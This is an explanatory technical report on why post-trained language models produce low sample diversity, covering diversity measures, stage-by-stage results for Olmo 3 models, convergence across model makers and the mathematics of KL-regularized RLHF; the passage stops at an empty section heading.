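# Low sample diversity in post-trained language models: consequences for red-teaming, synthetic data and simulated survey respondents

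## What is sample diversity, and how is it measured?

Sample diversity is how much a language model's outputs differ across repeated runs, on one prompt or a set of prompts. The assistants most people use tend to have little of it. A person who wants one good answer will seldom notice, because each answer looks fine on its own. Low diversity becomes a problem when many outputs have to represent a range of attacks that could break a system, examples for training another model, or opinions in a population.

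Requests for short stories show the pattern clearly. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four current models the prompt "Write a story" and four close variants of it, 1,000 times each, and collected 20,000 stories. A lighthouse appears in 51% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Of the stories from the Claude model in the test, 56% carry the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Novelists have no such habit. Per million words, the name Elias is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Researchers call this mode collapse: the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few kinds of answer although others are equally valid. (Model collapse is something else, the progressive loss of rare content when developers train models on the output of earlier models.)

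### Sampling from a distribution

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A model and a prompt therefore define a probability distribution over all possible responses, and each response is one sample from it. Sample diversity is low when a few kinds of response account for most of the probability.

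A model may still be able to produce the kinds of response that are missing from a small sample. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, yet even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words somewhere in its output. The variety comes from many rare responses, which a small sample rarely includes. If one kind of response has a probability of 1%, about 85% of sets of 16 samples will not contain it.

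Two settings change the token distribution during sampling. Temperature, T, raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the more likely token's probability to 0.99, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.75. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the less likely token in the example can never appear.

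Comparisons that ignore such settings can be misleading. For one OLMo model, *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that the share of distinct two-word sequences is 0.32 under greedy decoding, 0.53 under nucleus sampling and 0.57 when sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. The training text scores 0.71. Cautious settings do not account for all the repetition. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 25 models 50 times each at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9 with the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Plotted by meaning, the responses formed two visible groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

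### Base models and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human text. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer, another question or the rest of a forum thread. Post-training, usually done in several stages, makes the model follow instructions and behave as its developers want.

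In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models. The objective is still to predict the next token.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices and assigns a score to any response, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model's probability towards high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps it from straying too far. In the version that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

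R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL( π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x) )

Here RM is the reward model's score, π_RL is the model in training and π_SFT is the fine-tuned model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so differences in reward have more influence when β is smaller. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05.

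Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons but no separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers often chain these methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three lines of Olmo 3 models, two of which went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Because the model from each stage is public, researchers can see how each stage affects diversity.

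### Why a set of good items can be a bad set

In automated red-teaming, a model called an attack generator writes test inputs meant to make another model fail, so that developers can find and fix the failures. Kirk and colleagues name this as a task that needs a diverse output distribution. A thousand successful attacks that all rely on one trick expose only one weakness. Synthetic data, meaning training or test examples that a model writes, also needs diversity, because ten thousand correct and well-written exercises on the same few topics teach little more than a hundred would. In silicon sampling, a researcher has a language model answer survey questions in place of human respondents. If the simulated answers are all the same, the survey is misleading even when a real person would plausibly give that answer. According to the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of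 Language Models*, the validity of such simulated populations depends on whether they capture the conceptual diversity of a varied group of people.

Red-teaming, synthetic data generation and survey simulation are all sampling tasks. They need a range of outputs, and range is a property of the whole set, so checking items one at a time can't show that it is missing. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) contains an unusually clear example, because software could verify every answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered 128 graph problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. But the eight answers to a problem contained on average only 1.16 distinct solutions, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same solution. If the answers had been spread evenly over the possible solutions, about 19% of pairs would have matched.

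### Per-prompt diversity, cross-prompt diversity and fidelity

Kirk and colleagues distinguish per-prompt diversity from cross-prompt diversity. Both can be computed with any measure D that assigns a score to a set of texts. For per-prompt diversity, they drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, applied D to each set of 16, and averaged the 500 scores. For cross-prompt diversity, they pooled the first response to each prompt and applied D once to the resulting set of 500.

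A model can have one kind of diversity without the other. If it always answers a given question the same way but answers different questions very differently, it has no per-prompt diversity and plenty across prompts. The poems show the opposite weakness, repetition across prompts. Matthews and Hamilton requested 15 poetic forms on 248 subjects, and "light" kept turning up. Which kind of diversity matters depends on how someone uses the model. An attack generator that runs on one fixed instruction needs per-prompt diversity. Someone who uses a model to write one training example for each topic on a long list needs diversity across prompts. Part of the cross-prompt score comes from the list itself, so a comparison between models is fair only if they receive the same prompts.

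Neither quantity measures fidelity, which in this field means agreement with a known human distribution. More spread does not by itself mean higher fidelity. Suppose 70% of a population agrees with a statement and 30% disagrees. If a model's simulated respondents split 50/50, they show more spread than the population, but the share who agree is off by 20 percentage points. If they split 30/70, the spread matches the population's exactly, but the share who agree is off by 40 points.

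Measuring fidelity requires a reference distribution. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) makes matching a distribution of human values a training goal, and uses data that give the distribution for every question. Such data often exist for surveys, but nobody knows the right proportions for a request like "write a story". *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) raises this problem for measuring divergence from a desired distribution on open-ended questions. Karouzos and colleagues also caution that, on contested topics, statistical spread does not establish that different perspectives are present.

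### Measures that count words

The oldest measures are based on the wording of the text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. Words recur more often as a text grows, so long outputs score lower simply because of their length. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives the formula for an expectation-adjusted version (EAD), which corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected from the same number of uniformly random draws.

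These scores do not measure differences in meaning. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) reproduces a pair of replies from a human-written test set that illustrate this. A set containing "Sorry, but I don't agree." twice has ten words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. Replacing one copy with "I think you are wrong about that." gives twelve words, eleven of them different, and raises the score to 0.92, even though both replies express disagreement. If "You are right that is insane." replaces the paraphrase, the set contains two opposite opinions, but the score rises by only another 0.08, to 1.

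Stasaski and Hearst also compared measures on the whole test set, for which crowdworkers had written groups of replies that always varied in wording but had either high or low variety of meaning. Distinct-n had a correlation of 0.34 with the intended variety, compared with 0.59 for a sentence-embedding measure, 0.62 for the best entailment-based measure and 0.63 for human raters. On a second test set, where researchers had varied the sampling temperature instead, distinct-n reached 0.89 and most entailment measures did far worse. Temperature changes wording and meaning together, so distinct-n is a good proxy for variety of meaning there. Post-training can change them separately, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3 models, where word-level scores held steady or rose while meaning-level scores fell.

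### Measures that compare meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the two texts are. Mean pairwise embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of outputs. It is the most common measure of its type, but it is less reliable than its popularity suggests.

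The scale of similarity scores is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities above 0.8 for most sets of same-prompt answers, while randomly paired responses from their whole pool all fell between 0.1 and 0.2. The random pairs show roughly where the bottom of the scale lies, but they aren't a fair baseline, because even original answers to the same question share a subject. Embeddings are also more sensitive to wording than their users might want. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions to a mathematics problem took the same approach. They then had a model lightly reword solutions, for instance by changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0. After the rewording, same-approach pairs scored as further apart than pairs with different approaches, on both embedding distance and two-word overlap.

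Entailment-based diversity uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In the basic version by Stasaski and Hearst, each contradiction in a set of responses adds one point, each entailment subtracts one, and neutral pairs count for nothing. This works better for opinions and replies, where real alternatives often conflict, than for stories, because two stories about unrelated things don't contradict each other and so add nothing to the score. NLI models are also trained on single sentences, so researchers have to split longer texts before scoring them, and the method makes no sense for computer code. A high score can also be hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictions among a model's answers on contested topics reflected a range of stances or incoherence.

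### The Vendi Score and a worked example

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where the diversity of a habitat is the effective number of species in it. A habitat with ten species, one of which makes up nearly all the animals, has an effective number close to one. To apply the idea to texts, one fills an n-by-n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of samples, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to one, so they behave like the shares of different species. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

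Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

It runs from 1, when all samples are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

Suppose 16 samples fall into two groups, with identical texts within each group and a similarity of 0 between groups. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that the nonzero eigenvalues are then exactly the groups' shares of the samples. With eight samples in each group, the eigenvalues are both 0.5, the entropy is log 2, and the Vendi Score is 2.0. With fifteen in one group and one in the other, the eigenvalues are 15/16 and 1/16, the entropy is 0.234, and the score is about 1.26.

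Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of samples. Sixteen samples form 120 pairs, and a pair has a distance of 1 if its samples are in different groups and 0 otherwise. An 8/8 split has 64 pairs with a distance of 1, so the mean is 64/120, or 0.53. A 15/1 split has only 15 such pairs, so the mean is 0.125.

| How the 16 samples divide | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance | Number of groups |
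|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 and 1 | 1.26 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 8 and 8 | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four groups of 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Eight groups of 2 | 8.0 | 0.93 | 8 |
| All different | 16.0 | 1.0 | 16 |

Mean pairwise distance is already most of the way to its maximum when there are four kinds of answer. Going from four kinds to sixteen raises it by only 0.2, whereas the Vendi Score quadruples. This saturation is one of Friedman and Dieng's main objections to the measure.

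Real texts never divide so cleanly. If the 8/8 split stays the same but the similarity between the groups is 0.8, as it might be for two answers on one subject, the eigenvalues become 0.9 and 0.1, and the Vendi Score drops to 1.38. A reader who sees only that number cannot tell two equally common and closely related answers from one dominant answer with a rare and very different exception. *Beyond One Output* (2026) makes the general complaint that a single score hides the form a lack of variety takes. The Vendi Score also inherits every fault of the similarity function it uses. If that function is embedding cosine, agreement between the Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out. Because the score uses no reference and does not measure quality, random gibberish could score very high. Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside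 a quality measure.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They split diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items fall among them) and disparity (how different the kinds are), built datasets that varied only one of these at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built over the embedded texts, and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Both beat mean pairwise distance, which the researchers advise against using. No measure did well throughout, and some results changed with the embedding model. Each dataset held 10,000 sentences, so the ranking of measures may not carry over to 16 answers to one prompt. Still, the results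 are a good reason to distrust a finding that rests on mean pairwise distance alone.

### Counting kinds of answer

The remaining approach is to decide what counts as a different kind of answer and then count the kinds. Researchers can list the kinds in advance or derive them from the samples. Hamilton and Mimno chose a list of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper", and found at least one in 88.3% of the stories. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a distinct score. A classifier compares each output with the earlier ones and puts functionally equivalent outputs in one class. The score is the number of classes divided by the number of samples. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) measure whole corpora in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* by having a language model sort ten texts at a time into clusters and averaging the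 results over thousands of rounds.

Counts are easy to interpret, and they can follow the distinction a user cares about. Lee and colleagues had a language model group solutions by mathematical approach, and its groupings agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs, compared with 80% agreement between the human annotators. But a plain count ignores balance, so the 15/1 and 8/8 splits in the table above both count as two groups. That may suit red-teaming, where a single working attack of a new kind is a discovery. Coverage, the share of distinct kinds of failure or attack with at least one success, uses the same reasoning. A plain count would be useless for a survey, because the proportions are the result. Counts also grow with the number of samples, so a fair comparison between two models needs the same number from each. They also depend on how finely the categories are drawn, and if the list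 of categories is fixed, an answer outside it adds nothing to the score.

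## How much diversity does post-training remove?

In the Olmo 3 models, post-training removes about two-thirds of the variety in meaning among answers to the same prompt. Some of this loss is desirable because it removes wrong answers. The share of the loss that comes from wrong answers varies widely between tasks, so the overall figure is a poor guide for anyone who needs many samples for one purpose.

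### Early reports

The effect was reported before it was measured well. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 favored a few outputs where its base model, davinci, gave varied ones. The original title attributed this to RLHF, but *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples rather than using RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then compared models by the entropy of their outputs, which falls as probability concentrates on fewer outputs. The collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than under RLHF, and some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models.

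In a more controlled comparison in 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text and found that RLHF lowered both per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity relative to SFT. This pointed to reinforcement learning, whereas the forum posts had pointed to fine-tuning. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), papers still disagree about which method narrows outputs, and about whether GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, raises or lowers output entropy.

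One reason may be that the answer depends on the training data. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines a Llama model that was trained to summarise Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. Its semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. When SFT used only news, all six methods in the comparison scored 0.30 or 0.31. When it used a mixture of Reddit posts and news, scores ranged from 0.21 for DPO to 0.31.

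### Olmo 3, stage by stage

For their Olmo study, Karouzos and colleagues took 13 models with 7 billion parameters and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from news summaries and programming to stories and contested questions. The three lines share a base model:

- Think models learn from about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
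- Instruct models go through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million fine-tuning examples contain no reasoning and come from more sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero models, six in all, skip SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Diversity here is the mean pairwise embedding distance, averaged over the tasks.

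| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models end up with nearly the same average diversity, but it changes differently over the course of their training. The averages also obscure some odd changes on individual tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the DPO stage restored 21 points of the Instruct model's diversity, and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

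The average Vendi Score of 16 answers falls from about 3.4 to about 1.8 during post-training. Stories have the highest starting score and drop from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lines. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, the score falls from 4.6 to 1.6. On GSM8K, the final Think model scores 1.3, which means its 16 answers have little more variety than a single answer.

By contrast, wording mostly became more varied. The average EAD, the length-corrected word score, rose from 0.42 in the base model to 0.58 in the final Think model. In stories, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. EAD fell on five tasks, four of them in mathematics or code. Still, a developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that the model had become more varied.

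*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that, for the same increase in uncertainty per token, fine-tuned models gained nearly three times as much semantic diversity as base models. This is compatible with fine-tuned models having low overall diversity. A model can gain a lot of semantic diversity for each unit of added uncertainty and still produce few different meanings if it has little uncertainty.

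The comparison between Think and Instruct has a serious confound. Instruct's fine-tuning starts from the checkpoint that Think's fine-tuning produced, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The 38% in the table is therefore the loss that remained after a second round of SFT on more varied data. This suggests that fine-tuning can restore diversity as well as remove it, but it doesn't show how much diversity the same data would have removed from the base model. Instruct may also have lost more at DPO only because it had more diversity left at that point.

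The 93% for RL-Zero also needs careful interpretation, because reinforcement learning preserved diversity here in models that had not improved much over the base model on most tasks. The RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories above the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for stories from the final Think and Instruct models.

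Sampling settings don't explain the gap. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The base model's diversity was about 14% higher at 1.0, so using 0.6 throughout, if anything, understates how much diversity post-training removes.

Another possible cause of the lost diversity was the reasoning itself, since Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answered at once. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Diversity barely changed, and the final model's average, excluding summarisation, was 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

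The paper's text reports no recovery in diversity on any task, but its scores show diversity rising without reasoning on all three summarisation sets, and doubling on Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323. The summaries also became much worse. A judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the reference versions 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it, so the added variety may consist largely of bad summaries. For the other tasks, the experiment shows that the narrowing is in the trained weights and not in the reasoning format, but it does not rule out remedies such as different prompts or a higher temperature.

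### Larger models, and the base model as a yardstick

All these models are small by current standards, and the gap seems to grow with size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 series and from 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. Every model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model then labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels.

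Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. NoveltyBench, an earlier benchmark, first showed this decline with size in tuned models. Springer and colleagues found that it mostly persisted when they asked a model for several different stories at once, though the trend for Llama was then roughly flat. In every case, the tuned models' stories were less varied than those of their base models. Large models may therefore retain less diversity than the 34–38% retained in Olmo 3, although no one has followed a large model through every stage in the same way.

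Base models don't capture all human variety either. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* reports the same diversity gap between output and training text for Pythia and GPT-Neo, which have no post-training, as for OLMo. The gap appears across model sizes and decoding strategies. Expressing a post-trained model's diversity as a percentage of its base model's therefore leaves out whatever pretraining lost.

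### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

Much of the variety in a base model's output is useless. If 16 answers to an arithmetic problem contain nine different totals, at least eight are wrong, and training should remove them. On this view, a fall in diversity can simply reflect a rise in accuracy.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where software can check the answers to test whether training removes only errors. If it does, diversity among correct answers should stay the same. They measured diversity among all answers and among only the correct ones. The table compares the two for the final Instruct model, and its last column divides the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

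| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
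| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Completing functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary is close to this for most tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP it gives 38%, but the paper's scores imply that real narrowing is 62–65% for the final models. The 38% looks like the share that came from removing errors.

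HumanEval is the clearest case of harmless diversity loss, but the evidence for it is also the least reliable. The correct-only score covers only problems with at least two correct answers, and the base model solved HumanEval problems on just 1.6% of its attempts, so its score is based on a few problems, presumably easy ones. A comparison of program structure still supports the contrast between HumanEval and MBPP. Among correct programs, structural variety hardly changed on HumanEval (0.590 for the base model, 0.593 for Instruct) but fell from 0.927 to 0.693 on MBPP.

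Narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less effective. This common way to improve accuracy draws several answers and keeps the most frequent one, which helps only if the answers aren't all wrong together. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both about 49% accurate, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Majority voting over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

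Tests that allow many attempts suggest the same. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* describes a large 2025 comparison that counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens to hundreds. If training removed only errors, the base models should not have overtaken the trained ones.

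In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for post-training. They measure effective semantic diversity, which is the number of distinct outputs that meet a quality standard divided by the number of outputs drawn. In 108 open-ended programming tasks, a program meets the standard if it runs without errors on every test input, and two programs count as the same if they always return the same results. For 100 story prompts, a judge model scores quality and similarity.

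Which of two models ranks as more diverse can depend on whether failed programs are counted. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which four run, and all four do different things. A tuned model also writes 16, of which 14 run, and these show seven different behaviours. The base model's working programs are twice as varied (4/4 compared with 7/14), but its effective diversity, which counts all 16 programs, is lower (4/16 compared with 7/16).

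The Llama models in the study followed this pattern. Models with preference training, and especially reinforcement learning, often had lower diversity when the measure ignored quality, but they had higher diversity than the SFT and base models when it took quality into account, in both code and stories. Their working programs were still less varied, but they produced so many more of them that their total diversity was higher. The pairwise version of the measure calls for some caution because it counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model scores higher if about half its programs fail.

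This is consistent with the Olmo results. Shypula and colleagues measure how many usable and distinct items a fixed number of samples yields, which is what someone generating training data with an automatic filter wants to know. They do not measure how much probability the remaining rare answers have. The defence fails altogether for simulated surveys, because an unpopular opinion is not an error that training ought to remove. Think models lost 78% of their embedding diversity on PRISM. Narrow training may also make the missing views harder to obtain by asking for them, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using models they had trained towards one side of a value disagreement.

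Training can also increase diversity while reducing quality. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reduced the embedding similarity of small open-weight models' teaching materials by 20.6%, but only 75% of the resulting feedback comments met the study's standards for accuracy or relevance.

### Do different models give the same answers?

An obvious remedy for one model's repetition is to pool several models. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models from different makers differ. They built Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They then sampled more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, with 50 answers per request.

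For the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to each request came, on average, from about eight of the 25 models.

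These numbers show real convergence, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that answers to the same request have a median similarity of 0.70–0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with about 61% of same-request pairs in the original study, even though that study used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

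The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be one if the models were completely separate and about 22 if they were impossible to tell apart.

Schaeffer and colleagues also correct the best-known example, the metaphors about time. They had a language model label what each answer compares time to. Across the 43 original models, 90.2% of answers mention a river and 3.3% mention weaving, so one answer dominates, with many rare alternatives and no second large group. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might favour it heavily too. There is some evidence of a gap between models and humans in writing more generally. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites NoveltyBench for the finding that leading post-trained models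 vary substantially less than human writers.

Newer models are still repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues sampled 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 12 metaphor subjects. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the 2025 result. These companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't measure how much of the repetition came from post-training.

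Pooling answers from several models adds less diversity than one might expect from the number of models. Pooling equal numbers of answers averages the models' distributions, so if each model gives the same answer 80% of the time, about 80% of the pooled answers will be the same too. In the newer set, 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 models from three companies, involved a river.

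A pool of models can still add rare answers. Schaeffer and colleagues report the effective rank, which, like the Vendi Score, summarises how many independent directions a set of embeddings spreads over. It averaged 17.4 for a single model and 43.7 for the pool of 15. Some of that increase is due to sample size, since the pool had 750 answers per subject and each model had only 50, which limits its effective rank to 50. In the 2025 study, the least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, about the same as answers with different ideas, while the most similar pairs were well above that. Someone building a pool would probably gain more from a few models whose most common answers differ than from many models with the same most common answer.

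## Why does post-training make outputs more alike?

Post-training narrows outputs partly because a narrow model scores best on the objective that developers choose. When reinforcement learning has only a weak penalty for departing from the original model, small differences in reward become very large differences in probability, so a model can collapse even when training works perfectly. The data also narrow outputs, because raters tend to prefer familiar text and fine-tuning examples often come from a few similar sources. Most of these causes add to one another, but their effects should differ when several answers are equally good, so testing such cases is a way to tell them apart.

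### The best possible model under RLHF

With π for the model in training, π_ref for the starting model and r(y) for the reward for a response y, the RLHF objective for a single prompt is

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL term is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), so everything fits into one average:

J(π) = −β · E_π[ log π(y) − log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

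The values of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum over all responses, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J(π) = −β · KL( π ‖ π* ) + β log Z. The last term is the same for every π, so the best possible model is π*, which makes the KL divergence zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof of a result that earlier researchers had used. The result also matters for DPO, which targets the same objective, as Dierking and colleagues note.

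Z is impossible to compute for a real model, but it cancels when one compares two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and answer a earns 0.1 more reward. The table shows the result for several values of β.

| β | Odds of a to b | Share of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
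| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | practically 100% |

Kirk and colleagues used 0.05 in their summarisation experiments, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common.

Whether 0.1 is a small gap depends on the scale of the rewards, since dividing all rewards and β by ten leaves the trained model unchanged. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers a to b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). On that scale, a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose a only 52.5% of the time, but at β = 0.02 the trained model outputs a in 99.3% of samples.

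*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. The mathematics is right, but a nonzero probability is not much use to someone who draws only a few samples. At β = 0.02, only about one in ten sets of 16 answers would contain b, and at β = 0.001, b would practically never appear.

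### Equal rewards don't even things out

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), every correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their probabilities relative to one another stay as they were in the starting model.

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time, by a rare method 2% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. After ideal training with a small β, the wrong answers are nearly gone and the two methods have shares of about 94% and 6%. The common method is still 15 times as likely as the rare one, as it was before training. Lowering β further removes more errors but doesn't change this ratio.

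A rare answer can become more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two good answers had rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, but the higher-reward answer was only about a seventh as likely at the start. The formula makes them equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. Above that value, the answer that was more likely at the start remains so, and below it the higher-reward answer becomes more likely. A large β therefore preserves the starting model's preferences while a small β magnifies differences in reward, and neither spreads probability evenly over good answers except by coincidence.

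This is why GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse need not be an optimisation failure. With typical settings the target distribution is itself concentrated, so more computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to it. The argument is convincing for unequal rewards and a small β. For equal rewards, it explains why reinforcement learning doesn't repair an existing imbalance, but not why it would make one worse. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability, and a starting model with odds of 15 to 1 already fails that test.

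### How a majority crowds out a minority

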